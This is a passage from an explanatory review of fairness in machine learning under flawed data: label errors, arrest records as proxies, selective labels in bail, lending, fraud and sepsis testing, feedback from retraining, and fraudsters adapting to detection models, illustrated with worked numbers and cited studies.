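In the bank example in the first section, wrong labels made a model look worse than it was. They can also make the worse of two models look better. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 people are positive and that a quarter of those 400 are recorded as negative. The records then contain 300 positives and 700 negatives. The table compares a perfect model with one that exactly reproduces the records.

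| | Perfect model | Model that reproduces the records |
|---|---|---|
| Measured FPR | 100/700 = 14% | 0% |
| Measured FNR | 0% | 0% |
| Measured precision | 300/400 = 75% | 100% |
| True FPR | 0% | 0% |
| True FNR | 0% | 100/400 = 25% |

The auditor would prefer the second model, which misses a quarter of the positives. If another group had correct labels, the perfect model's false positive rate for that group would be zero, and the auditor would also conclude that the perfect model violated predictive equality.

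Label errors that are equally common in every group can mislead in the same way. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have 500 and 100 actual positives, and in each group 10% of positives are recorded as negative and 10% of negatives as positive. The first group has 450 correct and 50 false recorded positives, so a perfect model's measured true positive rate is 90%. The second has 90 correct and 90 false recorded positives, so the measured rate is 50%. The model seems to do worse on the second group only because the groups differ in prevalence.

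### Fairness constraints on wrong labels

A developer who sees such a gap may train the model under a constraint that equalises the measured rates. Wang and colleagues show that this can do harm. They consider two identical groups, one with correct labels and one with a fixed share of labels wrong in both directions. Any useful model has a lower measured true positive rate in the second group, because some of that group's recorded positives are actually negatives. A model that treats the groups alike can equalise the measured rates only by flagging actual positives and actual negatives equally often, which makes it useless.

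They tested this on US census records by reversing 30% of women's income labels and leaving men's unchanged. Their figures are consistent only if "positive" means an income of $50,000 or less. On that reading, an ordinary model misclassified 47% of high-earning men as low earners, and a model constrained to equalise true positive rates misclassified 84%. Accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73%, although all their labels were correct. Accuracy for women also fell, from 92% to 88%.

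However, the harm depends on the direction of the errors. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study a firm that accepts or rejects applicants. A previous decision-maker labelled only a fraction β of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group as qualified. The firm uses these records to choose an acceptance threshold for each group, subject to a fairness criterion. Liao and Naghizadeh examine whether its decisions satisfy the criterion on the true labels. They also analyse the reverse error, in which unqualified members of the advantaged group are labelled qualified.

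| Error in the records | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Unqualified members of the advantaged group labelled qualified | Holds | Fails | Holds |

Demographic parity holds in both cases because it doesn't use labels. Equal opportunity holds in the first case because the people still labelled qualified are a random sample of all qualified people, so their acceptance rate is right. Predictive equality fails because the recorded negatives include qualified people, just as they included 100 true positives in the evaluation example.

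Label errors can make a firm's decisions worse even when those decisions still satisfy a fairness criterion. Under demographic parity and equal opportunity, the errors raise the thresholds for both groups, so the firm turns away qualified people in both and loses money. If few enough members of the disadvantaged group are qualified, small errors move that group's threshold further under demographic parity than under equal opportunity, and in the experiments demographic parity cost the firm more. Under predictive equality, the errors can raise or lower the firm's profit.

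Having no fairness constraint can be even worse for the disadvantaged group. Liao and Naghizadeh treated real credit scores and repayment rates as accurate, then lowered the recorded repayment rates of black borrowers. Even at fairly low levels of error, a lender that maximised profit without a fairness constraint would have rejected every black applicant, while imposing any of the fairness criteria prevented this. Experiments on census and German credit records mostly matched the table, except that equal opportunity still held under the second kind of error in the German data, where nearly all qualified applicants were accepted anyway.

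These results conflict with another part of Wang and colleagues' theory. They give a formula for the true gap that remains after a developer has equalised both measured error rates:

gap in true positive rates = |measured TPR − measured FPR| × difference in ε⁺.

This formula implies that equal opportunity fails in the first row of the table, but Liao and Naghizadeh prove that it holds there. The formula assumes that a model trained on recorded labels can reflect the truth only through those labels, but the features also carry information about the truth. This is how a model can be more accurate than its labels. The objection doesn't undermine the general warning about constraints, but it does mean that the formula is not a safe way to estimate a hidden gap.

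### Arrest as a label for offending

A hospital can replace costs with a measure of illness it already has, but courts have no similar replacement for arrest records, because nobody records offences that police never discover. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, therefore ask how large the errors in arrest records would have to be to overturn a finding about fairness.

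They return to the COMPAS data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. They suppose that some white defendants reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assume that there were no false arrests and that every black defendant who reoffended was caught, though their method doesn't require these assumptions. If 12% of all white defendants reoffended without being caught, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate.

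One might expect equal reoffending rates to shrink the gaps in error rates, since unequal prevalence is the usual explanation for them. For the most part the opposite happens. The result depends on how many of the hidden offenders had high scores:

- If fewer than 23% did, the gap in FPR narrows but the gap in FNR widens.
- If between 23% and 52% did, both gaps widen.
- If more than 52% did, the gap in FNR narrows but the gap in FPR widens.

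The cutoffs are the false positive rate and the true positive rate for white defendants. The last case requires the tool to be better at identifying offenders who were not arrested than those who were, which Fogliato and colleagues consider unlikely.

Their formulas also show whether hidden offending could equalise the error rates. With ProPublica's counts, the FPRs could be equal only if at least about 29% of white defendants were hidden offenders, which is nearly half of those with no new arrest. At that minimum, all the hidden offenders would need to have low scores. No amount of hidden offending among white defendants would equalise the FNRs, because even if every white defendant with a high score had reoffended, their FNR would be 35%, compared with 28% for black defendants.

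Northpointe's defence is much more fragile. Precision was 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants, and just 33 hidden offenders with high scores, out of 2,454 white defendants, would close that gap. If hidden offenders made up 12% of white defendants and half of them had high scores, precision for white defendants would be about 76%. A high score would then mean a lower risk for a black defendant than for a white one, so the tool would be biased against black defendants by Northpointe's own standard. (ProPublica's mistake with the cutoff date affects the exact figures.)

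Whether white defendants have more hidden offences depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, while black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. Police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders more often for robbery and assault.

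The main reason was that arrest rates were lower in places where more offenders were black. The researchers suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against black victims, or that black communities with a history of over-policing may be less willing to cooperate. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included. Hidden offending may therefore be more common among black defendants for robbery and assault, in which case a correction based on drug arrests would make the labels worse.

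*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces the bounds for COMPAS with a more general method, which lets an analyst test many kinds of error. It warns that such an analysis gives a false sense of security if its assumptions are unrealistic.

### What a correction needs

If the error rates are known, a developer can correct for them during training. Wang and colleagues change the penalty for each mistake so that its average over the random flips equals the penalty on the true labels. In the example with ε⁺ = 25% and ε⁻ = 0, each recorded positive counts as 4/3 of a positive minus 1/3 of a negative. The 300 recorded positives then count as 400 positives and −100 negatives. Adding the 700 recorded negatives gives the true totals of 400 positives and 600 negatives.

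The error rates are rarely known, so Wang and colleagues also estimate them by training a model on the recorded labels and counting the records where it confidently predicts a different label. On five datasets, the estimated rates worked about as well as the true ones. But the researchers had created the errors in those datasets by flipping labels at random. If a model were trained on health costs, its predictions would match the costs, so this method would probably detect few errors.

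*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, a paper on models that outline objects in images, notes that existing corrections for label bias require either true labels or a known bias, but that label bias mainly occurs where true labels are expensive or impossible to obtain.

Some methods need only a small set of good records. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, use one to learn how much weight each ordinary training record should get, while keeping the models learned from different groups close to one another. Formally, the protected attribute must not affect the good records' labels and must also be unrelated to their features. An accurate sample of the hospital's patients would not qualify, because black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions and white patients 1.2.

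Other methods rely on an assumption about what fair data would look like instead of evidence about the errors. *GFLC* corrects labels to improve both demographic parity and accuracy. This is reasonable if the groups should have equal rates of positive labels, but in the care-management programme it would give black patients too few places, because they were sicker and needed more than an equal share. Favier and colleagues add that even a correction that gets the totals right may move the data further from the truth if it changes the wrong patients' labels.

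When the target itself is wrong, it helps to have several candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reanalyzes the hospital's data using AEquity, a measure based on how easily a model can learn a label for each group. Its researchers compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions on a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race, about 3% of the data. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels, though the method can only choose among labels already collected.

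Even if cost is the only label available, the choice of features matters. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because both reflect access to care, so a model that uses past spending may reproduce the bias more closely. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which features to use in the same kind of programme.

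## Bail, medical tests and blocked accounts: selective labels

Hospitals record a cost for every patient, even if cost is a poor measure of illness, but courts never learn whether the defendants they jail before trial would have returned for their hearings if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this situation, in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone observes. Lenders face it with the applicants they reject, and employers with the candidates they don't hire. *The Fragility of Fairness* examines 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods and finds selection bias, a broader category that includes selective labels, in 85% of them.

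Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. Judges release people who seem safe, and they may rely on things the court's data omit, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of people it under-represents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here, even if the data contain everything the judges knew. One reason is that if judges jail every defendant of a certain kind, the sample has nobody of that kind to weight.

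### Lenient and strict judges

Some judges release more defendants than others, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference to compare a model with human judges. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge's records then show what happens to people whom a stricter judge would have jailed.

Their method, called contraction, works like this. (The numbers are invented.)

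- A lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to return to court.
- A strict judge hears another 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 120 fail to return.
- To test a model at the strict judge's release rate, an analyst ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's risk score and removes the riskiest 200, as if the model had jailed them.
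- If 90 of those 200 failed to return, then 90 failures remain among the other 700. The model would have had 30 fewer failures than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this comparison showed that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending.

With contraction, the comparison is valid even if judges use information missing from the data. But cases must be randomly assigned, since a judge who hears milder cases will have fewer failures even without making better decisions. Contraction also can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's. And it tests a mixture of judge and model, in which the lenient judge jails 100 people, for example, and the model jails 200 more. If the model on its own would have released many of those 100, the result describes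 a different policy from using the model alone.

Contraction counts failures among released people, so it gives less information about false positives, which here are people jailed needlessly. In the example, 720 of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released returned to court, including 110 of the 200 the model removed. We still don't know whether the 100 defendants that judge jailed would have returned. The model's FPR is 110/720, or 15%, if none of them would have, and 210/820, or 26%, if all of them would have. Two groups with identical records could therefore have FPRs ten percentage points apart.

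Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) address this gap by imagining a "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone. If cases were randomly assigned, this judge's records would show the true rate of misconduct in each group. No real judge is that lenient, but an analyst can extrapolate from the most lenient judges, provided the trend continues beyond them. Using New York City bail cases, Arnold and colleagues look for features that differ between groups among people who would behave the same way if released. They report that removing these differences eliminated discrimination by their algorithms, and that correcting for the unseen outcomes also made the predictions more accurate.

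De-Arteaga and colleagues use the decisions of several experts differently. When the experts consistently reject the same kind of case, the method fills in the missing outcome as if they were right. This is reasonable if the agreement comes from expertise, but if the experts share a prejudice, the method will turn that prejudice into training labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves suggest using expert consistency to check whether a model may be prone to discrimination.

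### Three ways to record an unseen outcome

How an organisation handles cases whose outcomes it never saw determines which kind of bias appears in its data. Lenders and courts often drop these cases, hospitals often record untested patients as healthy, and banks often record blocked applications as fraud.

Suppose a bank has two groups of 10,000 applicants, each with 100 fraudsters. Its model catches 60 fraudsters in each group, and the other 40 reveal themselves later. The model also flags 5% of honest applicants in group A but only 2% in group B.

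| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True fraud | 100/10,000 = 1% | 100/10,000 = 1% |
| Honest applicants blocked | 495 | 198 |
| All applicants blocked | 555 | 258 |
| Recorded fraud if the bank drops blocked applications | 40/9,445 = 0.4% | 40/9,742 = 0.4% |
| Recorded fraud if it labels them honest | 40/10,000 = 0.4% | 40/10,000 = 0.4% |
| Recorded fraud if it labels them fraudulent | 595/10,000 = 6% | 298/10,000 = 3% |

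Dropping the blocked applications removes 60% of the fraudsters but few honest people, so the data are missing positives, as in Blum and Stangl's model. Labelling blocked applicants honest keeps everyone but gives 60% of the fraudsters the wrong label. Labelling them fraudulent instead gives honest people the wrong label, at a rate equal to the model's FPR. Two groups with the same amount of fraud then appear to differ twofold in prevalence, and most of the people recorded as fraudsters are honest (83% in group A and 66% in group B).

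The recorded rates match under the other two practices only because the model catches the same share of fraudsters in each group. If it caught 80 of the fraudsters in group B, the recorded fraud rate there would fall to 0.2% whether the bank dropped the blocked applications or labelled them honest, and group A's rate would seem twice as high.

### When a biased decision makes a group look better

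Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that an algorithm trained on data from prejudiced people's decisions can reverse their prejudices instead of copying them, depending on how unseen outcomes are handled in the data.

They model police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. An officer observes everything in the police data, including race, as well as things not recorded there, such as how a person is behaving. The officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is high enough to justify a search, but a biased officer applies a lower threshold to black people.

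Suppose that, among people with the same recorded features, half behave nervously and have a 40% chance of carrying contraband, while the other half are calm and have a 10% chance. This is true of both black and white people, so the correct prediction is 25% for everyone. Officers search white people if the chance is at least 20% and black people if it is at least 5%. They therefore search only the nervous white people, but all the black people. (These numbers are invented too.)

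| What the algorithm learns to predict | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 40% | 25% |
| Contraband, if unsearched people count as carrying none | 20% | 25% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |

An algorithm that learns only from searches rates black people as less risky, because officers searched so many of them with little reason for suspicion. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that as officers become more biased against black people, this algorithm's predictions for black people can fall but never rise, while its predictions for white people stay the same. With the same increase in bias, the other two algorithms' predictions for black people in the table can rise but never fall. A bank that stores blocked applications as fraud is similar to these two, because its labels partly record its own decisions.

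The reversal also occurs in lending. If loan officers hold one group to a higher standard, the members they accept will be unusually reliable, and a model trained on accepted borrowers will overrate the group. Conversely, a lender that relaxes its standards to help a group may make that group look less reliable in later data.

Bias reversal requires decision-makers to know something relevant that the data omit. It also requires accurate outcomes, so it would not apply to officers who plant evidence or ignore it. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers judge risks correctly but act on prejudice, and they note that discrimination based on stereotypes might have different effects. Their simulations with New York City's stop-and-frisk data illustrate the theory, but that dataset cannot show which kind of discrimination occurred. An analyst who finds that a model favours a group therefore can't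 conclude that earlier decisions treated the group well.

### Retraining on blocked accounts

A bank that labels blocked applications as fraud will train its next model on those labels, and that model will block more people and produce more fraud labels. Pombal and colleagues simulated this in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, using the same eight months of applications as their other experiments.

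They trained a model on three months of applications, chose its threshold using a fourth month and tested it on a fifth. Then they moved forward by a month, added the new data and repeated the process, for a total of four rounds. After the first round, they labelled every application that an earlier model had flagged as fraudulent, even if it was legitimate. Fraud that the models had missed kept its correct label. In each round they tried 50 configurations of LightGBM and used the one that scored best on these labels.

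The researchers set each threshold so that the model flagged 5% of the applicants recorded as honest, so the bank would have believed throughout that it was flagging 5% of honest applicants. Because the researchers had kept the original labels, they could also calculate the real FPR in the test month. For older applicants, it rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last, and for younger applicants it reached 15%. (The paper also gives 15% as the younger applicants' starting rate, but it describes the increase as threefold, so the correct starting rate is probably about 5%.)

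Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference between the believed and real rates. Suppose there are 9,900 honest applicants each month, and the first model blocks 5% of them, or 495. The records now show these people as fraudsters, so only 9,405 applicants count as honest. The next model is allowed to flag 5% of those, or 470. If it has also learned to flag everyone who resembles the original 495, it will block 965 honest applicants, a real FPR of 9.7%. Under the same assumption, the following two models will have real FPRs of about 14% and 19%, though each will appear to satisfy the 5% limit.

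The gap between older and younger applicants also widened, and the bank's records would have understated it. Pombal and colleagues then gave each group its own threshold to equalise the FPRs on the recorded labels. In the test month, the real gap still tended to grow as wrong labels accumulated. Equalising the recorded rates gives little protection because those rates leave out the honest applicants whom earlier models blocked. If the records already mislabel 10% of one group's honest applicants as fraud and 3% of another's, thresholds that flag 5% of the rest could produce real FPRs of 14.5% and 7.9%.

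Discarding the oldest training data, a common practice in industry, seemed to bring the believed and real FPRs closer together but widened the gap between the groups. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a bank should deal with its selective labels before trying to equalise error rates, and their results support this. The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the bank already had a fraud model when it collected the data, and the "real" labels may therefore include some honest applicants whom that model had blocked.

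### Untested patients

Doctors decide whom to test, and some definitions of disease depend on the test. Under several definitions of sepsis, for instance, a patient without a blood culture counts as not having it. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study what happens if doctors test some groups less than others, a problem they call disparate censorship. The recorded label is

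recorded label = true label × tested,

where each term is 1 or 0. If 100 people in each of two groups are ill, and doctors test 80 of them in one group and 40 in the other, the first group will appear to have twice as much illness. A model trained on these labels may then recommend fewer tests for the second group, whose illness will be missed again.

An alternative is to train only on tested patients. With enough data, this will give correct predictions if doctors choose whom to test using only the recorded features and the patient's group, and if patients with the same features have the same risk of illness whatever their group. But it discards the data on untested patients, and it works poorly for kinds of patients who are rarely tested.

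Chang and Wiens use data from all the patients and apply a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model.

1. Train a model of illness on the tested patients. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of getting a test, using the features and the group.
2. Keep the test results for tested patients. Give each untested patient a provisional label, which is the first model's current estimate of the chance of illness.
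3. Retrain the model of illness on all patients, with a penalty that lowers the estimate for an untested patient if similar patients usually get tests.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

For an untested patient with a provisional label Q, a predicted chance of illness ŷ and a predicted chance of testing t̂, the penalty is −Q · log(1 − ŷt̂). If Q is 30%, the best-fitting estimate of ŷ stays at 30% when such patients are never tested and falls to about 23% when they are nearly always tested. This offsets the tendency of a model trained on the recorded labels to overestimate illness among people who get more tests. The correction is a deliberate choice rather than a finding from the data, because the lack of a test is not evidence that a patient was healthy.

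In the main simulation, a quarter of the patients were tested. One group had half the other's rate of illness but was twice as likely to be tested. The new method ranked an ill patient above a healthy one 79% of the time, compared with 66% for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. Training on tested patients alone did slightly better, at 82%, but its worst result was 62% when Chang and Wiens varied how illness depended on the features, compared with 77% for the new method. The new method also had the smallest typical difference in performance between groups, by a narrow margin.

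They then used records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had received the test for sepsis. They treated the existing labels as true and hid some of them according to various invented testing policies. The new method typically ranked patients correctly 62% of the time, compared with 63% for a model that saw all the labels and 59% for the best alternative. Three alternatives had smaller gaps between black and white patients, but one of these ranked patients worse than guessing. Since even the model with all the labels was not very accurate, this is better evidence about how to handle missing labels than about how to detect sepsis.

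The method's main weakness is its assumption that doctors choose whom to test using only recorded information. If they also respond to signs of illness that nobody records, tested patients will be sicker than their features suggest, and the provisional labels for untested patients will be too high. The same kind of missing information causes bias reversal. The amount of testing also matters. When most patients got tests, training on those patients alone was good enough, and when very few did, every method in the simulation left large gaps between groups.

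### Accepting some people to learn about the rest

A lender can learn about the people it rejects by accepting some of them. The bank in the fraud example could open 50 randomly chosen accounts from the 555 it flagged in group A, and would probably find that about 45 belonged to honest customers. It would also let in about five fraudsters. Two papers from 2026 examine policies that take such risks repeatedly.

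Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, simulate a lender whose decisions affect applicants' credit scores. Borrowers' scores rise when they repay a loan and fall when they default, while rejected applicants' scores stay the same. The lender wants to maximise profit while keeping the gap between two groups small in every round.

Measuring the gap only among accepted applicants does not work. Equal opportunity, for example, compares the share of reliable applicants who get loans. Among people who got loans, that share is always 100%, so the measured gap is always zero. Valdrighi and colleagues instead use a model to fill in the missing outcomes. For the difference between groups in the share of people able to repay, this gives

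measured gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects, and ε is how far the model overestimates the repayment rate among those rejected. Suppose the model overestimates it by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the lender rejects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. The measured gap is then wrong by 3 points, even though the model is equally inaccurate for both.

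They estimate ε from people whom the lender accepted in earlier rounds, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now rejects. This requires that anyone whom the lender might reject previously had some chance of acceptance, a condition statisticians call overlap. Their algorithm therefore penalises policies that separate accepted and rejected applicants too sharply, as well as policies with a large estimated gap.

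| Simulated lender | Gap in true positive rates | Balance (starting from 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Measures fairness among accepted applicants (three methods) | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Estimates unseen outcomes (the new method) | 3 points | 1,246 |
| Sees every outcome when measuring fairness | 5 points | 1,157 |

The new method nearly eliminated the gap but reduced profit by about 60%. A version that always rejected the least promising applicants still kept the gap at 5 points, even though such rejections violate the overlap assumption. In a simulation of school admissions, however, no method reached the 5-point target, not even one that used every outcome to measure fairness. The initial differences between students were too large for the admission policy to remove.

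In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) argue that a lender should give particular consideration to applicants it is uncertain about. A group that has received few loans in the past has few repayment records, so predictions about its members are less precise, which leads a cautious lender to reject them. The researchers simulated ten quarters of lending, with all outcomes known in the first quarter. Some policies accepted a few borderline applicants, chosen at random, by their estimated chance of repayment or by the uncertainty of that estimate. Another policy did not accept anyone just to gather data, but included the estimated outcomes of rejected applicants when calculating its success.

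The policies that explored borderline cases performed about the same as each other and as a policy with no exploration. Counting the outcomes of rejected applicants greatly reduced the disparities at moderate levels of bias, with no loss of profit, but this result is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues define success so that rejecting a reliable applicant counts as a loss, yet the formula they give for training assigns the lender the same expected profit whether it accepts or rejects an applicant. If the repayment estimates are accurate, that formula gives the lender no reason to prefer one applicant to another. The policy also relies on repayment estimates learned from people who received loans, so it assumes that rejected applicants with the same features would have behaved similarly.

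Exploration has drawbacks that simulations leave out. Lee and colleagues point out that two people with the same features may get different decisions, which could breach discrimination law or seem unfair to customers. Exploration is harder to justify in criminal justice, where it means randomly releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful evaluation of AI systems essential but also harder, because people are reluctant to let an unproven system decide. Evaluators then have only existing human decisions as data.

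### Conclusions that hold whatever the outcomes were

If exploration is unacceptable, an analyst can ask which conclusions hold for every possible set of unseen outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies this idea to the choice between algorithms. An algorithm is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no alternative improves accuracy for either group, or fairness, without worsening at least one of the three. Whether an algorithm is on the frontier matters legally in the United States, where an employer's selection procedure can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests equally well.

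Their test assumes that the current algorithm was right in every case whose outcome is missing. Suppose a bank knows the outcomes for 700 of 1,000 applicants in a group, and its current algorithm is wrong about 100 of these. An alternative algorithm is wrong about 60 of the 700, and disagrees with the current one on 30 of the 300 applicants with unknown outcomes. Even if the current algorithm is right about all 30, the alternative makes 10 fewer errors. If they disagreed on 50 of the unknown cases, the bank could not be sure which was better.

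If the alternative passes this test in both groups and doesn't widen the difference in their acceptance rates, it is the better choice whatever the unseen outcomes are. Liu and colleagues prove that if no alternative passes, some possible set of outcomes puts the current algorithm on the frontier. If one passes, their method finds the algorithm with the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy for both groups.

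This result makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing, so it holds even if judges know things that aren't in the data. It applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, counts false positives and false negatives as equally bad, and measures fairness by demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes. It also requires the data to include observed positives and negatives among people with each combination of features, so it excludes courts that never release a certain kind of defendant. For other measures of fairness and accuracy, Liu and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes, whether or not those outcomes were observed. They can then estimate the whole frontier, but the estimate would be wrong if judges used information that isn't recorded. Their October 2026 draft is theoretical, and applications to real data are still to come.

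Bounds can easily be too wide to be useful. *The Fragility of Fairness* calculates them for a model trained on census data to have equal error rates across groups. With up to 5% of labels wrong and up to 5% of the population missing, the gap in error rates could be as large as 100%. Across the paper's 14 datasets, such problems affected demographic parity the least and criteria based on precision the most.

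These methods also do not cover people who never apply. If women know that a firm rarely hires women, few will apply, and the firm may then hire the same proportion of male and female applicants. *The Fragility of Fairness* uses this example to argue that an analyst should decide which population matters before measuring fairness. That population could be everyone who applied to the firm or everyone who might have applied for similar jobs, but the firm's records include only the first group.

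## Fraudsters who adapt: adversarial evasion

A bank's fraud model trained on complete, correctly labelled records can still work badly a few months later, because fraudsters change their behaviour once it starts to catch them. This adversarial evasion counts as a data condition because a pattern that separated fraudsters from honest applicants in one group during training weakens or disappears once the model is in use.

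### A difference that disappears

Suppose a warning sign appears on 50% of fraudulent applications in group A, 10% of those in group B and 1% of honest applications in both. This is a class-conditional difference, and a model trained on these records will catch more of A's fraud than B's. Then A's fraudsters learn to avoid the sign, and it appears on only 10% of their applications too. An analyst who checked only for differences between groups would conclude that the data had become less biased, but the model now misses most of the fraud it used to catch in group A.

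*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models evasion as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can alter malicious cases but not innocent ones, and does so only if it gains more from fooling the classifier than it loses by making the change. For example, a spammer won't alter an e-mail so much that it no longer sells anything. In the notation used for the bank data, the distribution of fraudsters' features, P[X|Y=1,Z], differs between training and use, while that of honest people's features, P[X|Y=0,Z], stays the same.

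If honest applicants do not change, evasion cannot alter the false positive rate (FPR) until the bank changes its model or threshold. In the first section's example, the model caught 80 of 100 fraudsters and wrongly flagged 45 of 900 honest applicants. If the fraudsters adapt and the model catches only 40, the false negative rate (FNR) rises from 20% to 60% and precision falls from 64% to 47%, but the FPR stays at 5%. Honest applicants are harmed when the bank responds. If it lowers its threshold to catch 80 fraudsters again and must flag 180 honest applicants to do so, the FPR rises to 20%.

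Dalvi and colleagues also explain that methods for ordinary drift are not enough because they allow for data that changes over time, but not in response to the classifier. When a bank retrains on recent records, the new model learns the fraudsters' current habits, which gives them a reason to change again.

### Two features that stopped working

Pombal and colleagues tested the effect on fairness in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*. As in their experiment on features that work better for one group, they assigned the bank's records to two artificial groups of equal size and fraud rate, then added two artificial features that made fraud easier to detect in one group.

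They trained 50 LightGBM models and compared three settings:

- In the ideal setting, the two features remained as useful in the test months as they had been in training.
- In the adaptation setting, the features became useless in the test months, as if the group's fraudsters had learned to escape detection.
- In the unbiased baseline, the two features did not exist and the protected attribute was unrelated to everything else.

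In the adaptation setting, the models that had looked best in the ideal setting became worse at detecting fraud and less fair, even though they still had the bank's original features, as in the baseline. They had relied mostly on the two added features and failed to learn some useful patterns in the original ones. Other models did better after the adaptation, so a bank that chose its model by past performance would have chosen badly.

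Relying on the two features was right given the training data, which contained no sign that the features would stop working. Pombal and colleagues nevertheless call the models "lazy". They recommend methods robust to such shifts but do not test any. A bank could at least check how much fraud its model would still catch without its few strongest features.

The loss of fairness is harder to interpret than the loss of detection. The fairness measure was again the ratio of the groups' FPRs. Both this ratio and the 5% threshold depend only on honest applicants, so a trained model's ratio would have been the same in the ideal and adaptation settings if only the fraudsters had changed. The fall in fairness therefore implies that honest applicants' values of the two features changed as well. Honest customers' habits also drift in practice, but this goes beyond evasion as Dalvi and colleagues define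 it.

### The Bank Account Fraud suite

The bank's records are private, so other researchers cannot repeat this experiment on them. Jesus and colleagues published a substitute, the Bank Account Fraud suite of six synthetic datasets with a million applications each. They added random noise to the real records, grouped ages and incomes into bands, and trained a neural network to generate similar records with 30 features. They sampled from its output to create a base version and five variants, each with a known bias. The first six months are for training and the last two for testing.

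The protected attribute is age, split at 50. In the table, "separability" refers to two added features, like those in the adaptation experiment, that can make fraud easier to detect in one group.

| Dataset | Share of records (younger / older) | Fraud rate (younger / older) | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | Nothing added |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Nothing added |
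| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | Nothing added |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Higher for younger people |
| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | Training: 0.3% / 1.7%; test: 1.5% / 1.5% | Nothing added |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Training: higher for younger people; test: equal |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 LightGBM models on each dataset, without any fairness method. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud had an FPR ratio of about 0.3, so honest older applicants were more than three times as likely to be blocked as honest younger ones. With an overall FPR of 5%, the bank would block about 11% of honest older applicants and 3% of honest younger ones.

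Many models were fairer on Variant I, where the fraud rates are equal, although fairness varied more from model to model. Surprisingly, models were no less fair on Variant II than on the base, despite its larger gap in fraud rates. But Variant II also changes the group sizes, so it does not isolate the effect of prevalence. Changing the group sizes also changes the share of honest applicants blocked in each group at the same fairness ratio. If half the applicants are older, a ratio of 0.3 means that the bank blocks about 8% of honest older applicants and 2% of honest younger ones.

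Variants II and IV both have a large prevalence gap in training, but in IV the gap disappears in the test months. Models caught less fraud on IV, which Jesus and colleagues attribute to patterns that no longer held. A simpler explanation for much of the drop may be that a smaller share of the fraudsters were in the older group. Suppose a model catches 60% of the fraud among older applicants and 20% among younger ones. In Variant II, 83% of the fraudsters are in the older group, so the model catches 53% of all fraud. In the test months of Variant IV, only half are, so the same model catches 40%, even though it is no worse at detecting fraud in either group.

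Variants III and V are a better test of evasion. In both, two features make fraud easier to detect among younger applicants during training, but in V they stop doing so in the test months. The models caught much less fraud on V than on III. They were also no fairer, even though the groups were equal in V's test data, because the models had learned from data in which the groups differed.

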